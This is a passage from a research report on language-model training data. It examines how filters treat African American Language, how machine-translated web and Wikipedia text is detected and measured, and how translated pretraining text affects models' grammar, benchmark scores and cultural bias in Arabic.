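|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| C4 without the blocklist | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
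| C4 | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

FineWeb-Edu contains the pages from FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational, and its share is about one thirtieth of FineWeb's. The highest estimate, 0.18%, came from a sample of RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered corpus.

Deas and colleagues conclude that African American Language is underrepresented compared with US demographics. Black Americans are about 13% of the population, so the gap is large, but population share is a poor baseline for these figures. Many African Americans don't speak the variety, and those who do often write standard English, much as Egyptian journalists write Standard Arabic. The corpora also include English text from other countries. The table shows how rarely the classifier found African American Language, which is different from how much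 text Black Americans wrote.

The figures are probably too high even as a count of documents in the variety. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 texts from C4 that the classifier had labeled as African American Language. They found features of the variety in only 23.0% of the texts with the most confident labels, those given a probability above 0.9, compared with 44.7% of those between 0.5 and 0.6. Many of the mislabeled texts were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The classifier was trained on tweets, where such names were apparently strong clues to the variety.

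The readers also thought that 51% of the texts that did have features of the variety were probably not written by native speakers. Most of these didn't seem to be written by a human. Others came from companies whose social media accounts imitated African American speech in advertisements, or from forum users who exaggerated it. Song lyrics add to the distortion, since about 12% of the documents that the classifier had labeled in C4 shared substantial passages with hip hop lyrics.

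C4 has about 60,000 documents with a probability of at least 0.5. If the readers' results hold for all of them, about 25,000 contain features of African American Language, and native speakers wrote about 12,000 of those. That is one in 30,000 of all the documents in C4. This rough estimate leaves out genuine documents with a lower probability, and there could be many of them.

Deas and colleagues report that 28.9% of the African American Language texts in C4 were inappropriate for a model to generate and that 24.5% reinforced stereotypes. These figures deserve little weight because the readers who judged the texts hardly agreed about which were inappropriate, and their agreement about stereotypes was no better than chance.

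They also tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality on documents from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen of the filters gave lower scores to documents labeled as African American Language than to documents labeled as White Mainstream English, the variety that news sites and Wikipedia mostly use. However, the test used only documents that the classifier had given a probability of at least 0.8, and in C4, fewer than a third of such documents had features of African American Language. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, many of the documents with low scores were lists of names and search terms, which a quality filter ought to reject. A stronger test would use texts by native speakers of each variety, matched for subject and length.

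A second experiment compared transcribed conversations, tweets and hip hop lyrics that were much more certain to be in African American Language. Eleven of the 16 filters gave the conversations the highest scores. This suggests that the filters don't rate all kinds of African American Language equally low, but everyday conversations seldom appear in writing on the web. Deas and colleagues therefore think the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter.

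### What filtering gains and what it costs

Developers have good reasons to filter. Much of a raw crawl consists of repeated privacy notices, computer code, pornography and hate speech. The English part of the crawl behind C4 had 1.4 trillion tokens, and other cleaning rules removed about 86% of them before the blocklist was applied. Filtering can also produce better models, as it did for Swahili in FineWeb2. The C4 blocklist did part of what its developers intended, since readers in the study by Deas and colleagues found inappropriate or stereotyped text less often in the version that used it.

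But a filter that improves a corpus on average can still be unreliable on individual texts. Gururangan and colleagues compared scores from their copy of GPT-3's filter with other standards of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets did not differ significantly in score. The scores of essays from an English proficiency exam correlated only weakly with the examiners' grades (r = 0.12) and depended far more on which question the student answered. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. Because the filter doesn't reliably select for accuracy or good writing, its social harm isn't simply a result of selecting for them.

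Stricter filtering doesn't always produce a better model. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which aggressive use of a filter like GPT-3's made a model worse at later tasks. They argue that no corpus suits every purpose, and that developers should publish their criteria and test whose text each filter excludes. With a collection such as AboutMe, a developer could run this test before training by comparing removal rates for groups of pages on the same topic. They could then read a sample of the rejected pages to see whether they were junk.

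Keeping more text from an underrepresented group can also carry risks. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting it without the community's consent could expose private information, and that including more imitations and stereotypes would make the group's portrayal worse. They also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English. Those users may still want a chatbot to understand them when they write in their own variety of English, which requires a model to learn from genuine examples of it.

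## Detecting machine-translated text

A web page in Yoruba may be a machine translation of an English page. A language identifier correctly labels it as Yoruba, so its text counts towards the language's share of the data even though no Yoruba speaker wrote it. When a language's speakers publish little online, such pages can make up much of what a crawler finds in that language. Some developers also translate English text to get more training data, and *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) describes a corpus made this way in ten languages. Translations that nobody has declared are harder to find.

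### Traces in code, addresses and wording

The easiest evidence to find is in the page's code. Many site owners install a translation plug-in, an add-on that produces versions of every page in dozens of languages, and some plug-ins leave recognizable tags. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes searching for these tags and removing the text they marked when building HPLT v2, the predecessor of HPLT 3.0. This had to be done before text extraction, which removes the code. The search misses translations pasted into an ordinary page.

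Web addresses remain available longer, since many corpora store one with each document. Sites built from a template often serve the same content under many language codes, with the Yiddish version at yi.example.com or example.com/yi/, for example. A researcher can also look for the same sentence in many languages. This requires a very large collection to compare, but neither the code nor the address.

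Machine-translated text can also be detected by its wording. Translated text differs systematically from native text in the same language, and a classifier can learn these differences, known as translationese, from examples of both. In HPLT v2, a genre classifier labelled 3.3% of the English documents as machine-translated, even after the search for tags. This figure is rough because the classifier's F1 across all genres was 77% in the five languages used to train it and 66% in 11 others, and it gave another 23.6% of the English documents more than one label.

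Human judgments are not a reliable standard either. For *HPLT 3.0* (2025), Oepen, Arefev and colleagues had fluent speakers mark "unnatural" documents, a category that covered very obvious machine translation, keyword lists and boilerplate. The 95% range for the share marked was 0 to 5% for Yoruba and 24 to 30% for Czech. But one Czech reader marked 34% of the documents and another marked 1%, so the Czech figure depends heavily on the reader.

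### Sentences that appear in many languages

The best-known evidence on the amount of machine-translated text comes from *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024), which grouped 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages into sets of translations.

The study started from ccMatrix, a collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs from 32 Common Crawl archives dated December 2017 to February 2020. The pairs were found with LASER, a program that converts a sentence in any supported language into a list of numbers, so that sentences with the same meaning get similar lists. Two sentences with very similar lists became a pair.

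Thompson and colleagues grouped these pairs into sets, working from the best match to the worst. A pair started a new set if neither sentence had come up before. If one sentence was already in a set, the other joined it. An English–Spanish pair and an English–Portuguese pair with the same English sentence therefore became one set in three languages. The researchers counted each distinct sentence once and removed near-duplicates within a set, such as versions that differed only in punctuation.

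| Languages in the set | Sets (millions) | Sentences (millions) | Share of sentences | Estimated translation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,368 | 2,736 | 42.9% | 74.5 |
| 3–4 | 573 | 1,895 | 29.7% | 72.7 |
| 5–7 | 177 | 1,004 | 15.7% | 70.4 |
| 8 or more | 70 | 745 | 11.7% | 68.3 |

Sets of three or more languages contain 57.1% of the sentences. Sets tend to be larger for languages with less text. Sentences in the ten languages with the most text in ccMatrix belong to sets of 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 for the ten languages with the least.

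The quality scores come from CometQE, a program that predicts how people would rate a translation. Thompson and colleagues ran it on a million sentence pairs in each of eight translation directions. Pairs from sets of eight or more languages scored 6.2 points lower than pairs from sets of two. They conclude that machines made most of the translations in the large sets. This is plausible because few site owners would pay translators for twenty languages.

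Indirect translation pairs don't seem to explain the lower scores in large sets. When an English page is translated into French and German, the two translations match each other less closely than either matches the English, even if professionals wrote both, and large sets contain many such pairs. But if this caused the drop, French–German pairs should lose more quality in large sets than English–German pairs, and they lose slightly less (about 6 points against 6.5). The drop also appears at every sentence length, so the shorter sentences in large sets don't explain it either.

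The evidence is still indirect because the study examined sentences, not the pages' code. The makers of ParaCrawl, another collection of translated web text, provided some support by telling Thompson and colleagues that simple rules against common translation plug-ins remove most of their sentence pairs in low-resource languages that popular translation programs cover. On the other hand, LASER rates machine translations as closer to the source than human ones, by about 2.8% on average, so ccMatrix probably contains too many of them. The crawler may increase this excess by following links from a page to its translations.

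Finding a sentence in many languages doesn't prove that it was machine-translated. Bible verses also appear in many languages, and religious sentences make up 5.4% of the English in the largest sets of translations, compared with 3.4% in sets of two.

### Why 57% is not the share of the web

Of the sentences with at least one translation in the collection, 57.1% belong to sets of translations in three or more languages. People often misquote this figure as the share of the web that is machine-translated, but most sentences have no translation in the collection. Only 9.4% of the distinct English sentences in the underlying crawls had one, and 17.5% of the French ones.

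The sets also contain many original sentences. The 820 million sets of three or more languages contain 3,644 million sentences. If every set includes its original, at most 2,824 million of these sentences, or 44% of the whole collection, are translations, and humans translated some of them. The machine-translated share of all English sentences is probably far below 9.4%, because English is so often the source language.

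Thompson and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about small languages, that machine translation makes up a large fraction of all web text in them. This is plausible but was not directly measured for the smallest ones, because the total number of sentences was available for only 54 of the 90 languages. For the other 36, the study shows that translated sentences tend to belong to large sets of translations, but not how much untranslated text exists. The conclusion also can't extend to languages that no translation program covered at the time.

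That last group has since shrunk. MinT, a translation service that the Wikimedia Foundation launched in 2023, covers more than 200 languages, including more than 70 that previously had no machine translation, according to Diff's *Small wikis in the age of AI* (2026). The study's crawls all predate March 2020, so its percentages may be too low for today's web.

### What site owners choose to translate

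Thompson and colleagues had professional linguists sort 10,000 of the English sentences into 20 topics. "Conversation and opinion" made up 22.5% of sentences in translation sets covering two languages and 40.1% in sets covering eight or more. Business and finance fell from 10.6% to 6.6%, and news from 12.2% to 9.5%. Average sentence length also fell, from 104 characters to 60.

Short sentences are hard to classify out of context, and "conversation and opinion" may have become the label for those that fit nowhere else. Thompson and colleagues therefore searched the web for 100 of these sentences from highly translated sets. The vast majority came from articles that took little expertise to write, such as six tips for new boat owners or advice on being taken more seriously at work. They found no sign that the articles had been translated into English. Most likely, publishers wrote cheap articles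 in English to earn advertising money, then used a program to translate them into many languages to earn more. A low-resource language then receives a large amount of this material and has little text of its own, so the translations make up a large share of the total.

### An audit of the Yiddish pages in mC4

For Yiddish, an audit of a complete collection gives a much clearer answer. In *MAMELOSHNLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) checked all 143,708 pages labelled as Yiddish in mC4, a corpus of 101 languages made from Common Crawl, to see whether they could use the pages to build a Yiddish language model.

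The researchers first trained a classifier to separate Hebrew from Yiddish, because the two languages share a script. They used 108,000 Wikipedia sentences in each language. On 50,030 pages whose address indicated one of the languages, the classifier's label matched the address 99.6% of the time.

They then searched the addresses for Yiddish language codes. A code alone is weak evidence, because the Yiddish edition of the Forward, a genuine newspaper, also has one in its address. So they used an index of Common Crawl to count how many language editions each site had. In samples of 50 sites each, the suspected translations averaged 25 editions and the native sites fewer than one. They also inspected several hundred of the largest sites by hand. Most of the suspected translations offered gambling, games, pornography or mass-produced articles. Most native speakers live in Hasidic and other strictly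 Orthodox communities, which are very unlikely to have published such material.

| Category | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Known Yiddish sources | 60,587 | 42.2% |
| Suspected machine translation | 42,765 | 29.8% |
| Hebrew labelled as Yiddish | 31,485 | 21.9% |
| Other | 8,871 | 6.2% |

Vocabulary provided an independent check. Yiddish has many words of Hebrew or Aramaic origin, which translation programs tend to replace with Germanic or international ones. Words of Hebrew or Aramaic origin made up 10.2% of the content words on pages from known Yiddish sources, but only 3.6% of those on the suspected translations.

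The 29.8% figure is a minimum, since the remaining pages include fragments and multilingual templates that Katz and colleagues couldn't classify. The share is higher once the Hebrew pages are removed. At least 38% of the 112,223 pages left are machine-translated, or up to 46% if all the unclassified pages are too. Better language identification would correct the label on the roughly one-fifth of pages wrongly identified as Yiddish, but it wouldn't remove the machine translations.

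Yiddish may be an unusually bad case, because its speakers publish relatively little on the open web. Or it may be a fairly ordinary case that is unusually easy to audit, because the gambling sites stand out. A translated Swahili site about hotels or phone repairs would be much harder to distinguish from a local one.

### Wikipedia editions and forum posts

The smallest editions of Wikipedia, which developers often treat as the cleanest source for a small language, also contain machine-translated text. Kenneth Wehr, a German who took over managing the Greenlandic edition, began by deleting almost everything in it, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025). Volunteers on four African-language editions told the magazine that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine itself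 estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than several sentences in Inuktitut, a language of northern Canada, had machine-translated portions. The African figures are impressions, but they come from the volunteers who know the editions best.

Researchers can also look for evidence of machine translation in Wikipedia's public article histories. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked 889 articles in many languages. It flagged an article if its creator had used Wikipedia's own translation tool to make it or had a username ending in "bot", or if more than half of its recent editors had such usernames. This flagged 13.3% of all the articles. The share was 41.5% in Swahili (44 of 106 articles), 15% in Hindi and at most 7% in most European languages.

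These flags miss text that someone machine-translated elsewhere and pasted in, and they include machine-translated drafts that an editor carefully rewrote. The articles also covered subjects chosen for a comparison across languages, so the Swahili rate may not hold for the whole edition.

Articles that bots create by filling in a template are easier to filter out than machine translations, because they closely resemble one another. Such bots created nearly all of the more than six million articles in the Cebuano Wikipedia. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) found that editions with more bot articles lost more of their pages to near-duplicate removal (ρ = 0.63). Ordinary deduplication therefore removes many of these articles, but it would probably keep most machine translations, since each has a different source text.

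Machine drafts can be useful when people correct them. In the Indian-language Wikipedias, editors had used the translation tool to create 59,641 articles by May 2025, up from fewer than 11,000 three years earlier. Diff reports that editors delete these articles less often than ones written from scratch. But small editions have few people to check the drafts. The Gujarati Wikipedia has about 30,800 articles and had 84 active editors in a month.

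A machine translation can remain mostly the machine's wording even after a person corrects it. The Open Knowledge Association pays translators to correct AI drafts and has published 10,000 articles this way. The association's founder reports in Diff's *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026) that translators changed 27% of the AI's text in a sample of 119 articles. Neither "human" nor "machine" is an accurate label for such a page. Correction also doesn't always remove errors. In March 2026, Holwerda quoted a 404 Media report that Wikipedia editors had restricted a number of paid AI translators after finding invented content in their articles.

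Reddit now also translates posts automatically and publishes them at addresses with a language code, such as "tl=es" for Spanish, so what looks like a conversation among Spanish speakers may be a translated American thread. The crawls that Thompson and colleagues used are too old to include these pages. It is unclear how many are in newer corpora, but anyone with a corpus's list of addresses could count them by searching for the code.

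### How well classifiers work

When a page's code and address don't reveal machine translation, detection has to rely on the wording, and classifiers that do this are still unreliable. Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, tested two multilingual classifiers, mDeBERTa and XLM-R. For English and for Spanish, they trained each classifier on 110,000 sentences from European Union legal texts, about half translated by professionals and half by four open models. For Swahili and Afrikaans, they had only 3,000 training sentences per language, from the FLORES+ test set.

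The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of human translations and the share of machine translations that a classifier labels correctly. Guessing would give 50%. Each range shows the results for the two classifiers.

| Test text | Single sentences | Passages of up to 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English, legal | 66–71% | 66–80% |
| English, medical | 51–52% | 74–86% |
| English, conversational | 54–58% | 76–80% |
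| Spanish, legal | 64–65% | 69–77% |
| Spanish, medical | 66–67% | 78–80% |
| Afrikaans, FLORES+ | 64–67% | 87–97% |
| Afrikaans, conversational | 67–75% | 80–94% |
| Swahili, FLORES+ | 64–66% | 73–75% |
| Swahili, conversational | 55–59% | 62–84% |

Classifiers do better on longer passages in almost every case, because single sentences contain too little evidence. The results also depend on which model made the translation. In English and Spanish, Yemanberhan and colleagues also tested the classifiers on translations by three commercial models that were not represented in the training data. On passages, the classifiers detected 6 to 12 percentage points fewer of these than of translations by models that were. The researchers did not run this test for Swahili or Afrikaans, so the 97% for Afrikaans shows only that mDeBERTa can recognize translations by the four models represented in its training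 data.

Asking a general-purpose chatbot to detect machine translation works worse. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, recognized most human translations but caught only 14% to 30% of the English machine translations and 14% to 46% of the Swahili ones. With a few labelled examples in the prompt, they caught about 46% of the worst translations and 16% of the best. Newer models may do better, but machine translation is also improving.

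False alarms matter as much for an audit. On English and Spanish passages, the classifiers labelled between 19% and 36% of the human translations as machine-made. The better Swahili classifier for conversational text finds 86.6% of machine translations and wrongly flags 18.6% of human ones. If 5% of a corpus is machine-translated, this classifier would flag 22% of the corpus, and only a fifth of the flagged text would be machine-translated. Deleting all the flagged text would therefore remove mostly human-written Swahili.

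The same classifier can still give a usable estimate of the total. If *q* is the share of text it flags, *r* the share of machine translations it finds and *f* the share of other text it wrongly flags, then

machine-translated share = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

If the classifier flags 22% of a corpus, the formula gives (0.22 − 0.186) / (0.866 − 0.186) = 5%. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the accuracy of *r* and *f*. If 30% of a corpus is machine-translated by newer programs whose output the classifier detects only 70% of the time, the formula gives 23%.

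A further difficulty with *f* is that all the human text in this study was itself translated, while most of the genuine text in a web corpus is native. A classifier trained to tell native from translated text suits an audit better. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one such classifier for English labelled 90% of machine translations as translated, although its training data contained none. It also labelled as translated some text that language models had written directly in English, though the paper suggests that this may be an effect of one dataset. Conversely, *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) found that a detector of AI-written text flagged 57 Italian articles whose author had translated them from French. A classifier may therefore be unable to separate machine translation from other machine-written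 text on recent web pages.

### Auditing one language

An auditor should check site by site rather than page by page, because a few large sites often supply much of a small language's text. After removing pages in the wrong language with a classifier built for the language and its closest relatives, the auditor ranks the remaining sites by number of pages, looks for language codes in their addresses, and counts each site's other language editions in a Common Crawl index. If the original page code is available, searching it for tags left by translation plug-ins will find more suspect sites. Governments and churches also publish in many languages, so someone who knows the language has to look at the largest sites before labelling them.

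This produces three groups: known native sites, suspected translations and the rest. Fluent readers then judge a random sample of pages from each group, without knowing which group a page comes from. They need examples of what counts as machine translation, to avoid a disagreement like the one over Czech. Where the language has a feature that helps distinguish native text from translations, such as the Hebrew words in Yiddish, its frequency in each group provides a second check.

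Suppose a collection has 100,000 pages, of which 40,000 are from known native sites, 30,000 are suspected translations and 30,000 are unclear. The readers find machine translation on 2 of 100 pages from the native sites, 95 of 100 suspected pages and 50 of 200 unclear ones. The estimate is

0.02 × 40,000 + 0.95 × 30,000 + 0.25 × 30,000 = 36,800 pages

or 36.8%, with a margin of about 2.5 percentage points from sampling. Counting only the suspected pages would have given 30%. The auditor should also repeat the calculation in words or tokens and report the years of the crawls.

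## Testing what translated text carries from its source culture

What a model learns from a Hindi page that a program translated from English may differ from what it would learn from a Hindi speaker's page, because a translation keeps more of the original than its facts. The following passage is a constructed example. It stands for a piece of American advice that a program has translated into Hindi, shown here in English:

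> Your parents mean well, but you are thirty and the choice of job is yours. Tell them calmly that their questions hurt you. If they keep asking, it is fine to skip Thanksgiving this year. A therapist can help you practise saying no.

The translation keeps some of the English grammar and style. The Hindi may follow English word order, or render "mean well" word for word. The translation also keeps subject matter, such as Thanksgiving and the therapist, and assumptions about people and conduct. The passage assumes that an adult chooses a job alone, that people should put hurt feelings into words, and that staying away from a family gathering is an acceptable response to pressure.

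An editor could fix the word order and replace Thanksgiving with Diwali without changing the advice about parents. Both Hindi speakers and Americans disagree among themselves about that advice, so one passage proves little. But if most of the Hindi-language advice in a model's training data comes from American columns, this view of family will appear there more often than Hindi speakers express it.

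Researchers have tested grammar and style fairly thoroughly and subject matter to some extent. They have hardly tested the assumptions at all.

### Grammar and style

Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, trained small models on English text that Google's Gemma 3 had translated from 24 languages, including Swedish and Zulu. The text came from FineTranslations, an English translation of FineWeb2. Each model had 125 million parameters and was trained on either 100 megabytes or 1 gigabyte of text. For comparison, Kunz trained models of the same design on native English from FineWeb.

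The main measure was perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text. At each step the model gives some probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and the values for Kunz's models are comparable because the models all share a tokenizer.

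No model trained on translated text matched the model trained on native text on any of the four native English test texts. The table compares the native model with the best model trained on translated text, with the source language in brackets.

| Test text | Native, 100 MB | Best translated, 100 MB | Native, 1 GB | Best translated, 1 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikibooks | 19.1 | 20.1 (Czech) | 12.7 | 14.2 (Estonian) |
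| Wikivoyage | 24.1 | 25.9 (Maltese) | 15.6 | 16.9 (Maltese) |
| Wikinews | 18.4 | 19.4 (Swahili) | 11.8 | 13.3 (Swahili, Urdu) |
| FineWeb | 29.1 | 38.2 (Swedish) | 15.3 | 21.0 (Swedish) |

The gap is large on FineWeb, but that comparison is partly unfair because the native model was trained on another part of the same corpus. The gap is modest on the other three texts, but ten times as much training data didn't close it. On Wikibooks, the best translated model's perplexity was 5% higher than the native model's with 100 megabytes of training data and 12% higher with 1 gigabyte.

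The results for grammar were different. Kunz used a standard test of sentence pairs in which one sentence contains an error, and counted a model as right if it assigned the correct sentence a higher probability. With 100 megabytes of training text, the native model scored about 67%, and the models trained on translations from Swedish, Tamil and Northern Sámi did equally well or slightly better. With 1 gigabyte, the native model scored 75.4%, higher than every model trained on translations. Swedish came closest at 74.4%, and Javanese was the lowest of the languages that had a full gigabyte, at 69.0%. A small amount of translated text apparently teaches basic English grammar about as well as a small amount of native text, and native text is better only once a model has enough data to learn the finer points.

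The source language affected what the models learned. At the larger size, models did better on grammar when the source language's syntax resembled English (r = 0.61). Models trained on translations from two similar languages also predicted each other's text slightly better than models trained on translations from two unrelated languages. Kunz interprets this as evidence for "dialects" of translationese, a term from earlier research, but some of the resemblance comes from subject matter. The corpus translated from Telugu mentions 45,654 people's names, compared with 24,694 in an equally large sample of native English. Models trained on translations from Kannada and Tamil, the languages of neighbouring parts of India, were among the better models at predicting the text translated from Telugu, perhaps because their training text contained the same names.

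Kunz translated text into English because English has good tests, and regards the results as close to the best possible with translated text. Translation programs usually translate better into English than out of it, but developers mostly need text in other languages.

Two studies in that direction also found weaker language skills, though less consistently. In *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, Velasco and Roque (2025) trained some models on native Indonesian or Tamil text and others on text machine-translated from English. On Indonesian sentence pairs, the models trained on translated text scored 48 to 51%, no better than guessing, while those trained on native text scored 52 to 57%. In Tamil, the model trained on native text scored higher at two of three model sizes and lower at the third.

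*Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* introduces TransWebLLM, a model trained on English educational pages and their machine translations into nine languages, including French. On French reasoning tests, it matched CroissantLLM, a bilingual model trained on far more French. On tests of French grammar and vocabulary, it averaged 65%, the lowest of eight models, compared with 79% for CroissantLLM. The scores are all consistent with tests of 119 questions each, so small differences mean little, but a 14-point gap is unlikely to be chance.

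### Benchmark scores and local knowledge

The largest test of translated training text so far, *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026), seems at first to show that such text is better than native text. The team translated 155 million English documents, about 100 billion tokens, into 36 languages, producing 4.8 trillion tokens. In some small languages, the translated text far exceeds the native text in HPLT 3.0, with 182 times as much in Maltese and 153 times as much in Irish.

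They then trained models with about 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each of either translated text or native web text from HPLT v2. On average across Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the model trained on translations reached the native model's final benchmark score after 28 billion tokens, 72% fewer. After the full 100 billion, its score was about 15% higher than the native model's in relative terms.

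This doesn't show that translating a text makes it better training material. The English documents were the ones that a quality classifier had scored highest in Nemotron-CC, a filtered version of Common Crawl. HPLT v2 went through a different and probably less strict selection. Two things therefore changed at once, and the experiment fills only two of the four cells that a full comparison needs:

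| | General web text | Strictly selected web text |
|---|---|---|
| Native | Tested (HPLT v2) | Not tested |
| Translated from English | Not tested | Tested (MultiSynt/MT) |

If better source documents raised the score by 20% and translation lowered it by 4%, the net gain would be the same 15% (1.20 × 0.96 ≈ 1.15). Idahl and colleagues accept that source quality could account for the whole gain. They add that developers may still face the choice tested in the study, because such a strict filter would leave very little native text in most of these languages. That is a fair practical point about the supply of good text, but the effect of translation remains unknown.

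The choice of tests also favors models trained on translated text, because many multilingual benchmarks are translated from English. For example, a set of American school science questions still tests American school science after it is translated into Swedish, and a model trained on translated English educational pages has read much about the same subjects in similar wording.

To measure this closeness, Idahl and colleagues compared benchmark questions with training documents by meaning, much as LASER compares sentences, and found the 20 documents nearest to each question. If the two corpora covered a benchmark's subjects equally well, about half of the nearest documents would come from each. The translated corpus supplied 82% of them for ARC-Challenge, the school science test, and 53% for HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely ending of a short description. It also supplied more than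 half for every other benchmark they checked.

Copied questions can't explain the gain, because removing the roughly 35,000 English documents that shared rare phrases with a benchmark made no difference to a smaller test model. The advantage is more general, and some of it is legitimate, since science is the same in Sweden and a Swedish user benefits if a model knows it. But a translated benchmark covers only what English authors thought worth asking about.

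Benchmark scores also don't reflect differences in style. In a small blind study with one native speaker for each of seven languages, the raters clearly preferred one family of translation programs. But Swedish models trained on good and on mediocre translations had almost the same benchmark scores. Swedish was the only language with a trained model for every version. Similarly, replacing TransWebLLM's translation program with a general language model hardly changed its French and Spanish scores.

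When an AI model judged free writing for fluency instead, better translations did produce better models, and none of them seemed less fluent than the model trained on native text. In 482 blind comparisons, however, human readers preferred the native-text model more often in Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish, and the translated-text model more often in Norwegian Bokmål. Half of the comparisons were in Swedish and only 20 were in Spanish, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to rely on an automatic judge alone.

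Models tuned on native examples can still outperform those tuned on translated examples when the test itself is translated. *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (2024) compared the two kinds of examples for instruction tuning, which follows pretraining. Models tuned on native examples did better on XQuAD, a reading test, but not on school mathematics or on a machine-translated exam of general knowledge. All three tests were translations, so the native advantage depends on the kind of task as well as the origin of the questions.

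### What Norwegian and Indonesian tests add

Tests written by local authors give the opposite result. Idahl and colleagues trained four models that differed only in their Norwegian text, two on native corpora and two on translations. In one test, the models completed Norwegian idioms. Another used quiz questions about Norway and the wider world from NRK, the public broadcaster. The two models trained on native text scored higher on both tests throughout training, in Bokmål and in Nynorsk. They also had higher average scores across all 33 task settings in the Norwegian collection.

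The models trained on translated text overtook the others late in training on two tests, one of common sense and one of elementary science, that Norwegians had adapted by hand from English. Whether the same four models lead or trail therefore depends on where the questions come from.

The native models probably lead because the English documents contained little about Norwegian broadcasters, towns and politicians. Translating more English pages about Norway could fill some of this gap. Idioms are harder to supply that way, since translators rarely have reason to use a saying that has no English counterpart. Source quality can't explain the lead, because the translated models had the more carefully selected documents. If that advantage carried over, it should have helped them with the quizzes. Each model was trained only once, so a small lead could be luck, but luck is unlikely to explain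 why two models led throughout on two tests.

The Indonesian evidence comes from TransWebLLM. Its developers tested it on COPAL-ID, a set of two-choice questions about everyday causes and effects that Indonesians wrote from scratch, in standard Indonesian and in the colloquial Indonesian of Jakarta. After training on well over 100 billion tokens of translated Indonesian, the model averaged 48.84%, about what guessing would give. After further training with general web text added, it averaged 57.61%.

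It is tempting to credit native text for the whole gain of nearly nine points, but several things changed together:

- The model trained on about 90 billion more tokens.
- About half of these were general web text, where the original corpus had been educational. The model may have needed everyday subjects, whoever wrote about them.
- The new text covered ten languages, and only about 4.5 billion tokens of it were Indonesian.
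- The Indonesian came from mC4, the corpus whose Yiddish pages included so much machine translation, so some of the "native" text may not have been native.

Extra training alone is the least likely of these explanations. The same step raised the model's average on ordinary Indonesian benchmarks by only 2.2 points, and its average across all ten languages by 0.8. Informal vocabulary doesn't seem to be the main cause either, because the score rose by 10 points in standard Indonesian and by 7 in the Jakarta version. Native authorship and everyday subject matter both remain possible explanations. Telling them apart would require translating general English web text into Indonesian, training the model on it for equally long, and seeing whether the score rises as much.

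### Western names in Arabic text

A corpus can also lean towards another culture through the names and things it mentions most often. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) built a test of this for Arabic. They collected about 20,000 names of people, dishes, drinks, clothes, places, authors, places of worship and sports clubs, and sorted them into Arab and Western. They also took 250 sentences from Arabic tweets in which only an Arab item fits, such as a remark about the writer's Arab cooking, and removed the item from each.

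Their Cultural Bias Score compares every Arab item with every Western one as a filling for the gap:

score = pairs in which the Western item is more probable / all pairs

With two Arab and two Western dishes there are four pairs. If the Western dish is more probable in three of them, the score is 75%. A model that used the sentence's context correctly would score close to 0%. The 16 models in the study mostly scored between 40% and 60%, and even those trained only on Arabic were in this range. Naous and colleagues describe this as a preference for Western items. A model that ignored the context and favoured neither culture would also score near 50%, so "failure to adapt" is the safer description for many of the models.

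To find out whether the training text was responsible, they trained a very simple model on each of six Arabic corpora. Each model predicts a word only from the three words before it, using counts from its corpus, so its score mostly reflects what the corpus contains. Arabic Wikipedia had the highest Western score, followed by a corpus of international news and then by web text from Common Crawl. Two corpora of local news and a collection of tweets had the lowest scores.

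Wikipedia's high score matters because developers rely heavily on the site. Naous and colleagues attribute the score to the many Arabic articles on Western subjects. For the web text, they suggest machine translation as a possible cause, but they didn't separate translated pages from native ones. Native pages can also contain many Western names, as when an Egyptian sports reporter covers the English Premier League. The low score for tweets also calls for caution, since the test sentences came from the same platform and resemble other tweets in subject and tone.

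Models favoured Western items more strongly when an Arabic sentence had a more English-like structure. If this holds generally, translationese could make Western content more likely in whatever the model writes next, besides making text sound stiff.

Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, show that part of the problem lies in the Arabic language and in how models process it. They extended the list to 58,086 items, each in both Arabic and English, and asked models to pick out the dish, place or name from the same short texts in both languages. The table shows the percentage that Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 got right.

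| Type of item | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Women's names | 63.4 | 77.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| Sports clubs | 68.6 | 79.0 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| Food | 84.1 | 84.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Drinks | 82.7 | 78.2 | 99.1 | 97.7 |

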